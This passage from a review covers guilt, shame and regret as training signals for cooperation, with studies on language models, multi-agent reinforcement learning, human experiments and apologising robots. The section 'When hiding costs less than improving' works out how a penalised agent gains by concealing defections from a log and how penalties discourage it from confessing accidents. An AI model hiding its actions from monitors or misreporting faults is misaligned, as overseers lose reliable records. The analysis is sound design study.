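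The model trained only on payoffs learned to defect. The one trained only on the penalty almost never broke the norm by the end of training, and it came to prefer cooperation in general, even though defecting against a defector carried no penalty. The model trained on both payoffs and the penalty also learned to keep the norm, but still defected about half the time. In another test, switching models to a moral reward after 500 episodes of training on payoffs partly reversed their selfish behaviour.

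When tested on four other games with new labels for the actions, the penalty-trained model still almost always kept the norm. But it mostly defected after its partner defected, so, like tit-for-tat, it would cope badly with accidental defections. The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated almost regardless of the game or its partner's last move, even in a game where each player gets 4 points if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate.

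Changes to the prompt showed that some of this learning was shallow. The models' choices changed little when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the prompt told a story without numbers, about two flatmates who could clean or wait for the other to do it, the models' choices were closer to random, although the morally trained models still leaned towards cooperation. When the researchers reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model looked more cooperative than the morally trained ones. It had apparently learned to pick a position in the table as well as a strategy.

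Later work has tried other training methods and larger models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on example answers instead of training it with penalties. The examples all come from a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, and a formula that combines self-interest with a moral motive generated them.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on moral rewards, including a version of the game-based rewards. After this training, the largest model held up better against hostile prompts, but its accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. Singh checked whether badly formatted answers explained the drop and found that the model had changed its judgements. The two smaller models lost no accuracy.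 A designer who measured only cooperation in the game would miss the largest model's decline in moral judgement elsewhere.

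## Shame as a penalty for being seen to fall short

Unlike most of the guilt penalties described so far, a shame penalty depends on what others see. If the public log from the opening example recorded how much of the server each program leaves for others, a designer could give program A the penalty

k × max(standard − recorded contribution, 0),

where k sets the price of each unit of shortfall. A guilt penalty would use B's loss instead. The difference also matters when the log is wrong. If it records a grab that never happened, A loses points although B has lost nothing.

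*Guilt, Shame, and Games with Belief-Dependent Preferences* (Battigalli, 2008) similarly defines shame as a dislike of others thinking that one is bad or chose a bad action. Shame therefore depends on what the others have learned by the end of the game.

Human shame also seems to depend more on how others judge a person than on what the person did. In *The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018), 57 women played a public goods game, in which players can put money into a pool that grows and is then split equally among them. Each woman was then told either that everyone in her group wanted to keep working with her or that nobody did, supposedly because she had given too little. The experimenters had chosen the feedback at random. Women who were told that the group had rejected them felt more ashamed, and how much they had given made no difference. The effect was about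 as large among the 25 who had given everything, although with so few people it was only marginally significant.

### Exposure and cooperation in people

Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2011), in *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, tested whether people give more when they expect to be exposed. They put 180 first-year students into groups of six classmates, who would keep meeting during the term. Each student received $12 and decided in each of 12 rounds whether to put $1 into a shared pool. A screen showed every contribution under a pseudonym. In ten of the groups, the students knew that after round 10 the two who had given least would have to stand up and write their names under the words "I donated least". In ten others, the two who had given most would do the same under "I donated most". In the remaining ten groups, all the students stayed anonymous.

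Over the first ten rounds, groups under threat of shame gave an average of $33.8 out of a possible $60, compared with $32.6 for groups with the prospect of honour and $22.1 for anonymous groups. The threat of shame raised giving across the group, not only among the stingiest students.

The effect of shame faded once the exposure was over. Students in the shame groups contributed in 56% of their decisions in the first ten rounds but in only about 28% in round 12. No one else would be exposed by then, so they had lost their reason to give. Exposure did not visibly reform the students who went through it, whose contribution rate fell from about 30% to 15%. Honoured students still contributed in 55% of their decisions in round 12, though they had been the most generous to begin with.

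While Jacquet and colleagues studied the threat of shame, De Hooge, Breugelmans and Zeelenberg (2008), in *Not so ugly after all*, studied people who already felt it. In their 2007 experiments, writing about a shameful memory had not made students more generous to a stranger. They suspected that shame increases generosity only if the partner knows about the failure, so they repeated the ten-coin game with partners who knew and partners who did not. To induce shame, they had students imagine a disastrous presentation, recall a shameful event, or receive a fake test result that the rest of the group could see. The table gives the average number of coins that self-interested students gave away.

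| Source of shame | Partner knew: shame | Partner knew: control | Partner did not know: shame | Partner did not know: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined presentation | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Recalled event | 6.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Fake test result | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

Shame made self-interested students more generous, but only towards someone who knew about their failure. In the first and third experiments, students who had failed in front of one person were no more generous to a different person. Shame had no significant effect on students with a cooperative disposition. The same pattern appeared in a fourth experiment, on everyday helping. The failures were mostly embarrassments that had not harmed the partner, so the extra coins were not compensation.

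People who feel ashamed sometimes try again instead of hiding. In *Restore and protect motivations following shame* (de Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2010), 41% of students who imagined giving a disastrous presentation wanted to give another one, compared with 18% of those who imagined an ordinary one. The paper explains this by two motives, to restore a damaged self-image and to protect it from further damage. *A functionalist account of shame-induced behaviour* (2011) found that when repair is too risky or difficult, the motive to restore weakens but the motive to protect does not. People are then more likely to withdraw, which suggests that shame is least effective at correcting the faults that are hardest to fix.

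### Agents that compare their work with the group's

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave learning agents a related penalty in Cleanup, where groups of five must leave the apples to clean the water. Each agent's reward is what it earns in the game plus

r_i = −α × max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β × max(c_self − c̄, 0).

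Here c_self is a running score of the agent's own cleaning, and c̄ is the group's average as the agent perceives it. Each step spent cleaning adds 1 to the score, which fades by 3% per step. The formula has the same form as inequity aversion but compares work instead of rewards. With α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, the penalty for being one point behind the average is about 15 times the penalty for being one point ahead. McKee and colleagues call this a motivation for reputation, and the α term is the part that resembles shame.

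They trained 120 agents in an *identifiable* condition, where each agent received data on everyone's cleaning, and another 120 in an *anonymous* condition, where it received data only on agents within nine squares. They also had 120 people play both versions. In the identifiable version, each player had a different colour and everyone could see five bars showing how much each player had cleaned. In the anonymous version, the other players all looked the same and each player saw only their own bar.

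| Group average per episode | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: points | 604 | 339 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| People: points | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |

Both agents and people cleaned more when they were identifiable. They also took turns at cleaning more often, though the difference was much smaller for people. The agents' scores can't be compared with the people's because the two versions of the game had different settings.

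Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, report the same experiment and interpret it more fully. They explain the penalty by *competitive altruism*, the theory that people try to look more generous than others because generosity attracts partners. They also argue that other mechanisms that produce cooperation in Cleanup, including inequity aversion, would not predict an effect of anonymity, since they do not depend on telling individuals apart. They suggest that groups took turns instead of dividing up the water because a cleaner returning to the apples is a reliable sign that someone else must go, whereas agents exploring at random would rarely discover territories.

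The competitive interpretation fits the formula only loosely. An agent that cleans more than average loses points through β, so the penalty gives it a reason to match the average but not to exceed it. If nobody cleans, the average is zero and nobody incurs a penalty, however dirty the water gets. Anonymous groups of people still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable groups and earned 80% as many points, although Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation.

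A bigger problem is that the penalty doesn't depend on being seen, which makes the mechanism closer to conformity than to shame. Anonymity limits what each agent knows about the others' cleaning. (The 2025 article describes this as adding noise to the data instead of limiting its range.) It doesn't affect how well others can see the agent, and the formula has no term for being seen. An agent that cleans too little incurs the penalty even if no other agent is watching, provided it knows that the others have cleaned more. In principle, it could lower the standard by staying away from agents that clean.

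The human players were more concerned about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8 when they were anonymous. But they could also see who had cleaned, which makes it easier to take turns and to fine free riders. Such information can change behaviour by itself. In *Effects of co-players' identity and reputation in the public goods game* (Sampaio, Freitas and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 759 people, participants gave less when they learned that their co-players had been free riders and more when their co-players had cooperated. Faces or names made a difference only when combined with this information about past behaviour. The agents and the people in Cleanup may therefore have cooperated more for different reasons.

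### Explicit models of shame

Few computational models represent shame by name. *On the biological and cultural evolution of shame* (2014) reports that, in its simulated societies, shame always spread eventually, but so did shamelessness, and the two alternated.

*Coping with shame and sense of guilt* (Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi, 2009) defines shame and guilt in a formal logic of beliefs and actions. Each agent has *significant others*, whose standards it wants to meet. An agent feels guilty about an action if it believes that the result violates a significant other's standards and that it could have avoided the violation by not taking that action. It feels ashamed if it believes that the violation would have happened anyway because it was unable to prevent it. An agent with consistent beliefs therefore cannot feel both guilt and shame about the same action towards the same significant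 other.

This definition does not require the judge to know what the agent did, although Turrini and colleagues describe the goal of an ashamed person as reducing exposure. Their formal rules give agents two ways to cope. Agents with high self-esteem can drop the judge from their significant others, so that the judge's standards no longer count. Agents with low self-esteem change their beliefs about what they could have done. A guilty agent decides that it could not have avoided the violation, which is roughly the belief that triggers shame. An ashamed agent decides that it could have avoided it, which is roughly the belief that triggers guilt. Such an agent could alternate between guilt and shame without ever repairing anything. Turrini and colleagues mention repair as a response to guilt, but they do not include it in their formal rules.

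The logic was not run as a simulation, so it is not evidence about how learning agents behave. It does list ways a penalty can disappear while the harm remains. An agent that can edit its list of judges, or its record of what it could have done, may find doing so easier than changing its conduct.

### When hiding costs less than improving

Suppose B shares the server. A finishes two jobs by sharing and three by grabbing. An open grab shows up in the log half the time, and A then loses k points. A can also hide a grab, perhaps by splitting it into many small requests. This takes 0.3 points of effort and cuts the chance of being logged to 10%. A's expected score is 2 if it shares, 3 − 0.5k if it grabs openly, and 3 − 0.1k − 0.3 if it grabs and hides.

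| Shame penalty k | Share | Grab openly | Grab and hide | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.75 | 2.65 | Grab openly |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Grab and hide |
| 8 | 2 | −1 | 1.9 | Share |

If A could not hide, any penalty above 2 would make it share. Because A can hide, the penalty has to exceed 7, and at any penalty between 0.75 and 7, A does best by grabbing in secret. More generally, if hiding takes h points and leaves a probability q of getting caught, grabbing in secret beats sharing under a penalty of k whenever h + qk is less than the one point that A gains by grabbing. If hiding always works and takes less than a point, no penalty is large enough to make A share.

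A designer who judged the penalty by the log would be badly misled. When A switches from open to hidden grabs, the share of rounds with a recorded grab falls from 50% to 10%, but A still grabs in every round.

False records raise the penalty needed to make A share. If the log wrongly shows A not sharing in 5% of the rounds in which it shares, sharing is worth only 2 − 0.05k, and the penalty must exceed 14 before A prefers to share. A higher penalty also means that an innocent program loses more each time the log is wrong.

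A guilt penalty based on B's actual loss would remove this reason to hide, because hiding the grab does not give B its jobs back. But if A can interfere with how the loss is measured, for example by corrupting B's job count, it again has a choice between improving and hiding.

This reasoning assumes an agent that maximises its score, and the experiments do not test it. Jacquet and colleagues recorded every contribution on a screen, and McKee's agents received their cleaning data directly from the game, so nobody could fake a contribution. In the 2008 experiments, the partners who prompted generosity already knew about the failure. So the positive results for shame come from settings where concealment was impossible or too late.

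Some evidence suggests that people hide what they are ashamed of when they can. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) describes computing students who felt ashamed of using AI for their work and disclosed it selectively. The shame made them more aware of their AI use but did not appear to help them regulate it. These are students' own accounts, so they cannot establish that shame caused the secrecy. But if shame is a penalty for being seen to fall short, we would expect this pattern when staying quiet is easy and changing a habit is hard.

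Shame also discourages an agent from reporting an accident. Suppose A grabbed the server by mistake and the log has a 50% chance of showing it. If k is 4, A expects to lose 2 points by staying silent and is certain to lose 4 by confessing. A does better by confessing only if the penalty for an admitted fault is below 2 points. Likewise, training a model to admit its faults requires a penalty for admitting a fault that is lower than the expected penalty for hiding it. But a lower penalty for confession also does less to deter deliberate grabs. If A lost less than one point for an admitted grab, it could grab in every round, confess each time and still gain overall.

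## Regret as a learning rule

Guilt and shame penalties change an agent's score, whereas regret changes only how the agent learns from its score, by shifting the agent towards choices that would have scored higher. Regret can therefore lead to cooperation only where cooperating seems to score higher, which depends on how the agent assumes its partner will react.

The standard measure is *external regret*. Suppose an agent plays Ω rounds, and write u(a, b) for its payoff when it plays a and its partner plays b. If they played a_t and b_t in round t, the agent's external regret is

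R_ext = max_k Σ u(k, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

where both sums run over all the rounds and k is any single action. The first sum is what the agent would have earned by playing k throughout, against the moves its partner actually made. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps expected external regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, propose a rule called *regret matching*. In its simplest form, the agent does the following after each round:

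1. It works out what each action would have earned against its partner's latest move, and adds this to a running total for that action.
2. It subtracts its own actual earnings from each total. A positive difference is its regret for not having played that action, and a negative difference counts as zero.
3. It picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the regrets. If no regret is positive, it can play anything.

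Suppose a program sends its jobs to one of three queues each round and has finished 12 jobs so far. It would have finished 18 if it had always used the first queue, 15 with the second and 10 with the third. Its regret for each queue is the number of extra jobs it would have finished by always using that queue, which gives 6, 3 and 0. In the next round it therefore picks the first queue with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 0.

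An agent that follows this rule will, in the long run, earn at least as much per round as the best fixed action would have earned against the same moves, however the other players behave. The agent does not need to predict the other players' moves.

Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure calculates regret separately for each pair of actions j and k, as how much more the agent would have earned by playing k every time it played j. If the agent has just played j, it switches to k with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise repeats j. If all players do this, the frequencies of their joint moves converge to the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, players act as if a referee privately recommended a move to each of them and nobody could gain by disobeying. A traffic light at a crossroads is one example. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium,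 but the reverse is not true.

### Why regret matching leads to defection

In the server game, grabbing always earns program A one point more than sharing. Its regret for not having grabbed therefore equals the number of rounds in which it shared, and it never has any regret for not having shared. Under the simple rule, one round of sharing makes A grab in every later round. Under the finer rule, A takes longer to start grabbing but never goes back to sharing once it does. Mutual grabbing is also the game's only correlated equilibrium, because any player would gain by disobeying a recommendation to share.

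An agent using this rule learns whatever the payoffs reward. If a guilt penalty took more than one point off A's score for each grab, A would learn to share under the same rule. In the stag hunt, a hunter that has only hunted hares will switch to the stag if its partner hunted the stag in more than half of those rounds. Learning by external regret rules out cooperation only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and it does so even when B plays tit-for-tat and A would be much better off sharing.

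### Counting the partner's reaction

External regret goes wrong with tit-for-tat because it holds the partner's moves fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the partner reacts to the moves the agent really made while the agent secretly plays something else. They propose *policy regret* instead. In terms of payoffs, it is

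R_pol = max_k Σ u(k, b_t(k)) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

where b_t(k) is the move the partner would have made in round t if the agent had played k from the start. The two measures give opposite verdicts on 20 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner:

| A's play | A's points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Always grab | 22 | 0 | 18 |

When A grabs every time, B grabs too, which makes sharing look like a bad choice for A. Arora, Dekel and Tewari warn about algorithms like this, which keep regret low by making the alternatives look bad instead of learning to choose well.

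A cannot keep both kinds of regret low with this partner. Each time A shares, its external regret rises by one point and its policy regret falls by one point, apart from a small effect in the last round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same conflict arises with other partners that respond to recent moves. In the paper's example, a player earns 3/4 per round by repeating one action. Switching once would earn it 1 in that round, but the partner's reply would leave it with 0 in the next.

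A can learn to share by making decisions less often. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method divides the game into blocks. The agent plays the same action throughout a block, and an ordinary no-regret algorithm treats the block's average payoff as the result of a single round. The algorithm must learn only from payoffs it has received, since A cannot observe how B would have answered a different move. With a tit-for-tat partner and blocks of ten rounds, a block of sharing earns 20 points if A shared in the previous block and 18 if it grabbed. A block of grabbing earns 12 points if A shared in the previous block and 10 if it grabbed. Sharing earns eight points more in either case, so A now regrets grabbing. Blocks of three rounds would be enough to make sharing the better choice.

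The method works with any partner whose reactions depend only on a limited number of recent moves, but learning takes longer. For a choice among a few actions, the guaranteed limit on regret grows with Ω^(2/3), where Ω is the number of rounds, compared with Ω^(1/2) for the best guarantees on external regret. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the limits are 10,000 and 1,000 points.

If the partner's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret. The proof uses an opponent that punishes a particular first move for the rest of the game, so an agent that makes that move can never recover. Grim trigger creates a similar problem because A has to grab once to find out how B responds, and after that B never shares again.

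Low policy regret does not always mean cooperation either. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that two players who both use common no-regret algorithms also end up with low policy regret. These algorithms change their behaviour slowly, so the last few moves hardly affect what they do next. If two such learners have settled into grabbing, A would gain nothing by sharing for a few rounds, because B would carry on grabbing.

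Minimising policy regret also favours exploiting anyone who does not retaliate. If B always shares, A earns 60 points over 20 rounds by always grabbing and 40 by always sharing, so always sharing leaves A with a policy regret of 20. An agent trained this way would treat a forgiving person worse than one who retaliates.

### Minimising regret before playing

Regret can also guide a choice made in advance, when the agent does not know what its partner will do. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) defines a strategy's regret as the most its payoff could fall short of the best reply's, across everything the partner might do. Players keep only the strategies with the smallest regret, then repeat the calculation assuming the others have done the same, until no more strategies can be discarded.

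Their main example is the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline damages two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a sum between $2 and $100. If the sums match, both owners receive that amount. Otherwise, the owner who named the lower sum receives that sum plus $2, and the other receives the lower sum minus $2. If one owner asks for $100, the other can get $101 by asking for $99. Asking for $1 less than the other owner pays off in the same way at every sum above $2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask for $2.

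Any request from $96 to $100 has a regret of $3, and lower requests have more. If both owners limit themselves to that range, $97 has the smallest regret, $2. Halpern and Pass compare this with an earlier experiment in which 45 members of the Game Theory Society each submitted a single number. Of these, 38 asked for at least $90 and only three asked for $2. A request for $97 did best, averaging $85.09 against all the entries, while a request for $2 averaged $3.92.

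The method gives more cooperative results than Nash equilibrium in several other games:

| Game | Nash equilibrium | Iterated regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms set prices up to $200, and the cheaper one makes all the sales | $0 or $1 | $100 |
| Two players claim shares of 100 and get nothing if the claims exceed it | Any division of the full 100 | 50 each |
| Centipede Game: players take turns to stop or continue, and the payoffs roughly double each round | Stop at once | Continue to the last round |
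| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect |

In the price game, customers pay more because of this cooperation. Halpern and Pass also report that both players act peacefully in Hawk-Dove, where a clash between two aggressive players is the worst outcome. With their payoffs, this result holds only if an aggressive player loses more in a clash than it gains from a peaceful opponent. The method can also lead to very poor results. In one coordination game, both players could earn over a million points but end up with 2 each because the better options could lead to more regret.

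In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting has no regret, so players who minimize regret defect. They also defect in every round of a repeated game if they allow for every possible partner, including one that starts by defecting and then cooperates only while the agent defects. Halpern and Pass consider this partner implausible. If players instead expect only partners that play tit-for-tat up to some round and then defect, minimizing regret can lead to cooperation. In 20 rounds of the server game, always grabbing has a regret of 19 points, because the partner might have cooperated to the end. Playing tit-for-tat until the last round and then grabbing has a regret of 2. A few similar strategies tie with it, but all of them keep cooperating until at least the last three rounds. The same regret rule can therefore produce defection or cooperation, depending on which partners the designer tells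 the agent to expect.

An opponent that knows an agent uses this method can exploit it. If the opponent expects the agent to request $97, it can request $96 and receive $98, leaving the agent with $94.

### Regret as a model of human learning

The match with human choices in the Traveler's Dilemma raises the question of whether people learn from regret. In *Predicting Human Interactive Learning by Regret-Driven Neural Networks*, Marchiori and Warglien (2008) built very simple networks that adjust their tendency to choose each action according to the gap between the payoff received and the best one available. These networks accurately predicted people's behaviour in experiments on 21 repeated games, and did much better than the same networks without regret.

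This is weak evidence that people use regret in this way. Marchiori and Warglien (2011) note that a *fictitious play* model predicted the same behaviour about as well. In fictitious play, players choose the best reply to the frequencies of their opponents' past moves, without calculating regret. The 21 games also had only mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. That excludes the prisoner's dilemma, so the results do not show whether regret makes people more or less cooperative.

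### Exploiting a no-regret learner

A program that follows a known learning rule is predictable. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study what an opponent can gain from this. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the opponent could earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner choose its best reply. The opponent can always earn about this much per round against a no-regret learner, and in some games it can earn more.

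In the game below, adapted from theirs, the opponent chooses the row and the learner the column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants Bottom and Right, but if it committed to Bottom, the learner would reply with Middle. The best it can get by committing to any strategy is 0.

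Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds. Left's total rises to 5, Right's stays at 0 and Middle's falls to −500, so the learner plays Left. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left loses a point per round and soon drops below Right, but Middle needs the remaining 500 rounds to get back to 0, so the learner plays Right almost to the end. The opponent collects 2 points per round for about 495 rounds, roughly 990 points in total, whereas commitment would have earned it nothing.

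The learner has almost no external regret, because no single column would have earned it more than about 0 over the whole game. But in nearly every round in which it played Right, Middle would have earned it a point. *Swap regret* detects this mistake by comparing actual play with replacing each action wherever it occurred:

R_swap = max_π Σ u(π(a_t), b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

where π assigns a replacement to every action. The learner's swap regret here is about 495. Many standard no-regret algorithms can be exploited in the same way, including *multiplicative weights*, which repeatedly increases the probability of actions that have done well.

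Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round from a learner with no swap regret, or from any no-regret learner that has only two actions. In the server game, the Stackelberg value is one job per round, because the learner will come to grab no matter what the opponent does. A no-regret learner is therefore well protected in this game, but only because it does not cooperate.

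Designers can convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Later work supports this as a defence. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proves that no other algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. However, the protection has limits:

- It can take a very long time to arrive, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows, and games with private information need stronger conditions.
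- It does not carry over directly to games in which players have a fixed budget, such as many advertising auctions. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), a learner there cannot even guarantee low regret.
- It can cost both sides money. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) cites contract settings in which the learner and its opponent both earn more if the learner is open to manipulation.

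*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) notes that finding a nearly optimal manipulation of multiplicative weights is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every game. That offers little safety in practice, because an opponent needs only a profitable manipulation, and the one above takes a single switch. The same paper gives a more practical defence for single-item auctions. Any no-regret algorithm becomes resistant to a strategic auctioneer if the bidding program bases its bids on where its value for the item ranks among the values it might have had.

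### Regret in language models

Researchers also use the word "regret" for things other than a gap in payoffs. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) examines models' written expressions of regret and the internal activity that accompanies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses "regretful" for a model's internal state after a mistake in a mathematics problem. When a model began to define a quantity it could not yet calculate, a simple classifier could usually detect the error from the model's internal activity. Neither kind of regret measures how much a model loses by its choices, so a model can apologise after every bad decision and still have high external regret.

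Park and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret as a gap in payoffs. They gave language models repeated decisions and told them after each round the payoff each option would have given. In many but not all of these problems, including repeated games, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret algorithm. The models had no special training for this.

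Decisions are harder when a model sees only the result of the option it chose. *TextBandit* (2025) tested four small open models on such choices, described only in words. Qwen3-4B reduced its regret quickly, but the larger Qwen3-8B kept choosing badly.

Reasoning before answering can greatly reduce a language model's regret. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates regret caused by wrong beliefs from regret caused by acting badly on the model's beliefs. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's normalised regret fell from 0.042 with minimal reasoning to 0.005 with a lot of reasoning, nearly all because it acted better on its beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.007 without reasoning and 0.005 with it. The models made single decisions under uncertainty with no opponent, so these results do not show how they would handle a partner that reacts.

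Researchers have also begun to train models to have less regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes a *regret loss*, a training objective that penalises a model for the regret it builds up over a sequence of decisions. In follow-up work from 2025, further training with regret-based signals helped models adapt in single-agent tasks. The 2026 paper adds a version for swap regret and studies it in a network far smaller than a language model. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) instead starts from a model's ordinary training. It examines when a model that learns to predict the next move in records of past games will also make low-regret decisions.

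The swap-regret objective could make language-model agents harder to exploit, and its designers hope it will lead groups of agents to equilibrium. In the server game, everyone grabs at equilibrium. Training on policy regret would teach a model to share with a tit-for-tat partner, but also to grab from a partner that never retaliates.

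## Machines that show regret or apologise to people

A regret rule changes what an agent learns, whether or not anyone is watching, but a display of regret can change what a person does next without changing the agent. If a person decided how program B uses the server, program A could influence that decision by showing a sad face or saying "I'm sorry", because people use such signals to guess what a partner wants.

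### Reading intentions from a face

Psychologists often explain emotions as the result of *appraisal*, in which people judge events against their goals. In *Reading people's minds from emotion expressions in interdependent decision making*, de Melo, Gratch and colleagues (2014) propose that observers run this process backwards. Suppose a virtual agent defects on a person who cooperated, takes 7 points, leaves the person 2 and then shows regret. The person can reason as follows:

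1. The agent has just received the highest payoff in the game.
2. It shows regret, which people feel when their own choice has led to something they did not want.
3. It must therefore care about something besides its own points, perhaps mutual cooperation.
4. It will probably cooperate in the next round.
5. Cooperating with it is worth the risk.

If an agent shows joy after defecting against a person who cooperated, this suggests that it meant to exploit the person and will do so again. The meaning of an expression also depends on the outcome, so regret after mutual cooperation suggests that the agent wishes it had defected. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reports that participants in the 2014 experiments inferred how their partners judged an outcome and used this to predict whether those partners would cooperate.

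The third step is the doubtful one for a machine, because it assumes that the agent's goals produced the expression. A script can pick a facial expression from a table that has no connection to how the agent chooses its moves.

### Regret and joy in the prisoner's dilemma

The 2019 experiment used such a script. In it, 468 people from the United States and 477 from Japan played 20 rounds with a partner that had a virtual face, and their points earned them tickets for a $30 lottery. The experimenters told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a machine, but everyone played against a tit-for-tat program that defected in the first round.

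Partners with cooperative expressions showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. Partners with competitive expressions did the reverse, and a third group kept a neutral face. The table gives the share of rounds in which participants cooperated.

| Partner's expressions | Face from another culture | Face from the participant's culture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.4% | 45.6% |
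| Neutral | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| Competitive | 29.3% | 29.0% |

Participants cooperated clearly more, by about 16 points, when the face showed cooperative expressions than when it showed competitive ones, but neither kind differed significantly from a neutral face. When the face came from another culture, participants cooperated less with machines than with supposed humans (34.5% compared with 41.2%). Cooperative expressions removed most of that bias, and a face from the participant's own culture removed it.

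de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, then varied the partner's strategy as well as its face. Their 321 participants played 20 rounds with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. The generous partner always cooperated after the participant had cooperated, and sometimes even after a defection. The extortionate partner cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after exploiting the participant, and otherwise defected.

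The partner's strategy changed cooperation by about 31 percentage points, and its expressions changed it by about 10. Cooperative expressions increased cooperation with the generous partner but made no significant difference for the extortionist, whose emotions participants rated as less genuine (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9). Participants' stated expectations of what the partner would do next accounted for more than half of the effect of expressions, as the backward reasoning predicts.

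There is only weak evidence that the partner's facial expressions had a different effect under the two strategies, and so only weak support for the conclusion that people see through a regretful exploiter. The standard test for this difference fell short of significance (p = 0.068). A second test was highly significant, but it compared the generous partner with cooperative faces against the other three combinations, and the large effect of strategy alone would help produce that result.

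The experiment is also weaker evidence about regret than it seems. A generous partner can exploit someone only in the round after that person has defected, so participants probably rarely saw it show regret for exploiting them. Those who cooperated with it mostly saw joy or regret after mutual cooperation. Much of the 10-point effect may therefore come from the partner looking pleased to cooperate, and little from it looking sorry for exploiting someone.

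Ignoring the extortionist's face did not earn participants more points either. Under the stated probabilities, someone who always cooperated with the extortionist would average about 3.9 points per round in the long run, while the extortionist would average 5.7, but someone who always defected would average only 3.

De Melo, Terada and Santos (2021), in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, found that people weighed a partner's initial reputation, past moves and expressions together. Some used the expressions to forgive partners that had defected, or to punish partners that had cooperated. Such forgiveness is useful to a partner that intends to improve. In the 2019 experiment, however, every partner played tit-for-tat whatever its face showed, so people who trusted a regretful face did well only because cooperating is usually the best reply to tit-for-tat.

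### Apologising at the moment of decision

Robots that guide people or carry things usually do harm by making errors, so researchers study whether people will rely on the robot again afterwards. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people followed a simulated robot through an office to a meeting room. A fire alarm then went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out by following the robot or finding their own way. In the emergency, 71% followed the robot if it had led them straight to the room, compared with 24% if it had taken them on a detour.

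The robot that took a detour could apologise ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here") or promise to be a better guide. Neither message made people significantly more likely to follow the robot when it was given straight after the detour. When the robot gave nearly the same message during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the effect depended on the words.

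Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, reproduced the effect of timing. 23% of participants followed the robot after an early message, compared with 70% after a late one and 53% when the late message disappeared after three seconds.

Robinette and colleagues suggest that a minute or so matters because a promise about "this time" is more concrete than one about a next time that may never come. Nayyar and Wagner considered fading memory as an explanation and shortened the survey between the two moments. The share of people who followed the robot then rose to 33% after an early message and fell to 58% after a late one. These changes would fit a short-lived memory of both the apology and the mistake, but neither was significant. Both experiments also excluded people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. In the second, this removed 234 of 558 participants,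 so the effect on everyone who meets such a robot may be smaller.

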